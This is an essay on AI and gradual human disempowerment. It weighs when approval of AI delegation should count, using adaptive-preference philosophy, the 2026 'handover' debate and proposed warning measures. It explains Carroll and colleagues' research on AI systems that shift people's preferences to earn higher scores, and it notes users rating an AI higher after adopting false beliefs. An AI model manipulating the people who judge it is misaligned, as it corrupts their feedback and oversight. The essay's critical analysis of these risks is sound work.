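In Aesop's fable, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have left. Elster contrasts the fox, who doesn't notice his preferences changing, with someone who deliberately learns to want what they can have, as Stoic philosophers recommended. Like the fox, a person who no longer has any say over the economy might decide that economic policy was always tedious.

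Complaints are a poor measure of harm when people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked people about their health. Almost half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. The economist Amartya Sen cited the survey to argue that people who expect little may not report how badly off they are.

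Preferences can also change because people learn something. A villager who moves to a city reluctantly may discover that she loves it. Elster suggests telling the two kinds of change apart by seeing what happens when the old option returns. If someone lowered the branch, the fox would probably want the grapes again, whereas the villager could go home and would still prefer the city. But if people had passed the point of no return, the old option could not return, so nobody could use this test to find out whether their contentment was real.

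In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes a "desired dystopia", a permanent state of the world that people want, though it falls far short of what they could have achieved. In one of his examples, people deliberately replace themselves with something much worse, such as machines that feel nothing, without realising that it is worse. Ord counts such worlds as existential catastrophes because he defines them as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people want it.

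His view requires a standard of good that doesn't depend on what the people in that world want. Someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants will deny that a desired dystopia is a dystopia. This disagreement is about what makes a life go well, so better evidence about AI can't resolve it.

John Stuart Mill's argument against voluntary slavery, in *On Liberty* (1859), avoids some of this difficulty. Mill thought that others should normally respect a person's choices about their own life, even foolish ones, for the sake of that person's freedom. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices. Respecting that choice for the sake of his freedom would defeat that purpose, so Mill concluded that nobody can be "free not to be free".

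Mill objects to the permanence of the arrangement, so he doesn't have to claim that he knows better than the slave what is good for him. His objection doesn't apply to someone who takes a strict job and can resign. Some defenders of liberty still reject his conclusion, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. But Nozick was discussing someone who gives up his own freedom, while a society that permanently handed its decisions to AI would also bind people who voted against doing so and people not yet born.

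### When AI can change the preferences that judge it

The fox's preference changes because the grapes are out of reach, and nobody intends it. An AI system could change people's preferences because doing so earns it a better score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this mathematically. Engineers usually represent a person's preferences with a single reward function, a rule that scores what the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change, using a model with five parts:

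M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of possible states of the person's mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability that an action will lead to a particular new state of the world and of the person's mind. R_θ is the score the person gives when their mind is in state θ, so they can score the same action differently at different times.

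In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them and scores each round of them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores each round at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals after three rounds are:

| What the AI does | By Bob's original preferences | By his preferences as a believer | By the preferences he has at the time |
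|---|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −300 | +300 | +100 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bob would tell the AI to leave him alone before the change, but would thank it afterwards. An AI system that aims for the highest score at each moment loses 100 points in the first round by converting Bob and earns them back in the second, so it comes out ahead from the third round onwards.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the person will give higher scores on average after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. Suppose a system loses 100 points when it changes someone's preferences, then gains 1 point a day. It will make the change if it plans a year ahead, but not if it plans only a month ahead. Shorter plans don't remove the problem, because some kinds of influence,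 such as clickbait, raise the system's score immediately.

Judging the AI by the person's original preferences also has problems. If Bob had started out as a believer, the AI would try to keep him one and draw him back if he began to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI judged by that original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

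The scores alone aren't enough to determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that looks good. Suppose the AI gives piano lessons to a child who hates them at first and loves them later. The scores could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet most people would approve of the lessons. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the change happened, which the scores don't include.

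The paper compares eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and all eight either permit bad influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. The strictest requires the AI's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Applying this to a society would be even harder, because someone would have to work out what people would have wanted if they had never used AI.

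### The case for letting people defer

People already leave important decisions to others who are better at making them. Most patients don't want to choose their own antibiotic. If self-driving cars crash much less often than human drivers, a person who insists on driving puts other people at risk. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and says the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

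The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, an AI system that reliably helped a country reach its own goals might have a better claim to authority than many governments. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and choosing a spouse is probably one of them.

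Anyone who would overrule people's approval also has to say who should have the power to do so. Suppose that 80% of voters want AI to run the tax system, and a committee of experts forbids it to protect human influence. The voters have then lost influence to the committee. The committee might also be wrong. People who say that AI has improved their lives usually know more about those lives than a philosopher does, and experts have often dismissed popular pleasures as corrupting, including novels in the eighteenth century.

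This objection is strong against dismissing people's approval merely because a critic dislikes what they chose, but weaker against keeping the choice open. If voters can return the tax system to human officials at the next election, nobody needs to decide today whether they were wise to hand it over.

### The argument over "handover"

Some people in the AI industry would go much further than the tax system. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a hopeful vision called "handover", in which people survive in comfort but entrust the direction of their future to a godlike AI. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built such an AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned, and what part most people's consent would play.

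The argument became public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that AI should take over decisions on which people's lives or safety depend, but has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

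Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Axios stood by its original report.

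Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car or drug, but less clear for a government. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but an AI system that decided every benefit claim, tax dispute and planning application would be doing much of the work of governing, even if ministers had only ever asked it to complete tasks. Gradual disempowerment happens this way, so leaders who all reject a handover could still bring one about.

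In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that handover is popular in AI circles around San Francisco but extremely unpopular with the public. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. The estimate is only a rough impression, since Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she wrote.

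Even the insiders' support may be partly resignation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take over the running of society a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Ball was giving his own views, not OpenAI's, as he notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture. An employee at a large AI company told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option. Resignation of this kind may later turn into endorsement, as it did for the fox who could not reach the grapes.

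If Williams is right about public opinion, people approve of many individual uses of AI but reject their combined effect. In surveys, they would then express strong support for their AI assistants and strong opposition to AI running the country. It would be a mistake to treat their support for assistants as consent to gradual disempowerment.

### When should approval count?

An approval deserves more weight if it is informed, if people can take it back, if what they approve of didn't produce it, and if it would have been acceptable by their earlier standards. Each condition rules out something that seems wrong, but also causes trouble if treated as absolute.

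People can be well informed about each use of AI they agree to and still know almost nothing about where those uses lead. A patient who agrees to an operation can ask how often it goes wrong, but nobody knows how much letting AI handle someone's correspondence adds to the risk that people will lose control of their institutions. Governments therefore shouldn't treat a million separate agreements to use AI as one informed agreement to the result. To seek that agreement, they would have to ask voters about the overall direction separately.

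Being able to withdraw approval is valuable because people change their minds. Britain joined what became the European Union in 1973 and confirmed the decision two years later, when 67% of voters chose to stay. In 2016, 52% voted to leave, and Britain left in 2020. It could reverse its decision because it still had its own parliament, courts and civil service. Even so, leaving was slow and expensive. If Britain had let those institutions decline, its legal right to leave would have been of little use.

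Some irrevocable choices, such as having children, are reasonable. Mill's argument applies most strongly when people give up the power to choose and when they do so on behalf of others, and a permanent transfer of government to AI would involve both.

Bob's gratitude counts for little because the AI he is grateful to created it. But a rule that discounted all approval shaped by the thing approved of would also discount people who are glad they went to school, since school helped form their opinion of it. A better test is whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. Teachers can tell pupils that they hope to make them love reading and still succeed, whereas a system that converts people by hiding the other side of an argument would fail if it explained what it was doing.

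Researchers could also compare people who use AI heavily with people randomly assigned to go without it for several months. If 70% of the users approved of letting AI make some public decision and 40% of the others did, the difference would show that using AI had changed people's minds, but not whether they had learned something or absorbed a bias. The researchers could then give everyone the strongest arguments on both sides and see whether the gap closed. Such trials will become harder to run as AI spreads, because the group without AI will still read, watch and talk to people who use it.

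Earlier standards would have protected Bob, but they can also protect injustice. In 1959, Swiss men voted by 67% to 33% against giving women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by 66% to 34%. If the standards of 1959 had been binding, Swiss women still couldn't vote in those elections. Earlier standards work better as a reason for delay than as a veto. If people in 2040 want an arrangement that would horrify people in 2026, they should have to look closely at what changed their minds before making it permanent.

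The ability to withdraw approval matters most, because a country that is badly informed, or that AI has misled, can recover if it can still change course.

### Defining a loss that people want

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment by whether people have a realistic way to regain influence, regardless of whether they are content. This seems right for people who would resist if they could, but less clearly right for people who have the means to take power back and never want to.

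Suppose AI makes 90% of public decisions in two countries, and nearly everyone in both is happy about it. In the first, opposition parties argue for returning some decisions to people, newspapers report the AI's mistakes, and trained officials could take over if voters chose that. In the second, the officials are just as well trained and the law allows the same change, but AI systems shape schooling and the news so thoroughly that nobody proposes it. Both countries have delegated most public decisions to AI, but people in the second have also lost the ability to reconsider that choice for themselves.

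A "realistic way to regain" influence should therefore include a realistic chance that people will come to want it back. This makes the definition harder to apply, because someone has to decide which influences on people's wishes are undue, and people already disagree about whether advertising and religious schools are. But it doesn't require claiming that contented people are mistaken about their own happiness.

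Approval can also bring the tipping point closer, since people who approve of the change won't resist it, and resistance might have slowed it. Approval causes a different problem for danger limits, because people's values can change. A generation that grew up with AI officials might raise the limit at each review, just as people who grew up at 2 °C of warming might accept 3 °C. Sweden makes this kind of drift in its constitution harder by normally requiring parliament to approve the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. A country could require something similar before loosening a limit on AI.

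### Raising the alarm when nobody complains

Satisfaction surveys would be a particularly bad warning system. The widows near Calcutta rarely reported poor health, and Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average. A regulator who treated approval as a sign of safety could worry less as the situation got worse.

Tests of what people can still do without AI don't have this weakness, because an office that takes three months to process a tax return by hand is still dependent on AI even if its staff are content. The regulator could also ask people again a month later. Someone who gives an AI-written message a thumbs up in the evening may feel differently after getting a reply, so the follow-up would reveal some regret that the first answer missed. It wouldn't identify people who still believed something false, so an investigator would have to check the facts independently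 in those cases.

Even a few dissenters are worth listening to. When 95% of people are satisfied, the other 5% may be cranks, or they may include the last people who remember how the work used to be done. A government could fund a small body to argue for taking decisions back from AI, much as courts appoint lawyers for defendants who everyone thinks are guilty. The body would often be wrong, but the public would keep hearing the argument for human control.

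Most of all, a warning needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose that human officials personally decide 90% of cases in 2026 and that the share falls by three percentage points a year, reaching 30% in 2046. People who judge by what was normal five years earlier will see a fall of 15 points in 2046, the same as in 2031, and may conclude that nothing much is happening. Only a comparison with 2026 will show the full fall of 60 points, and that is possible only if an agency recorded the 2026 figure and kept measuring in the same way.
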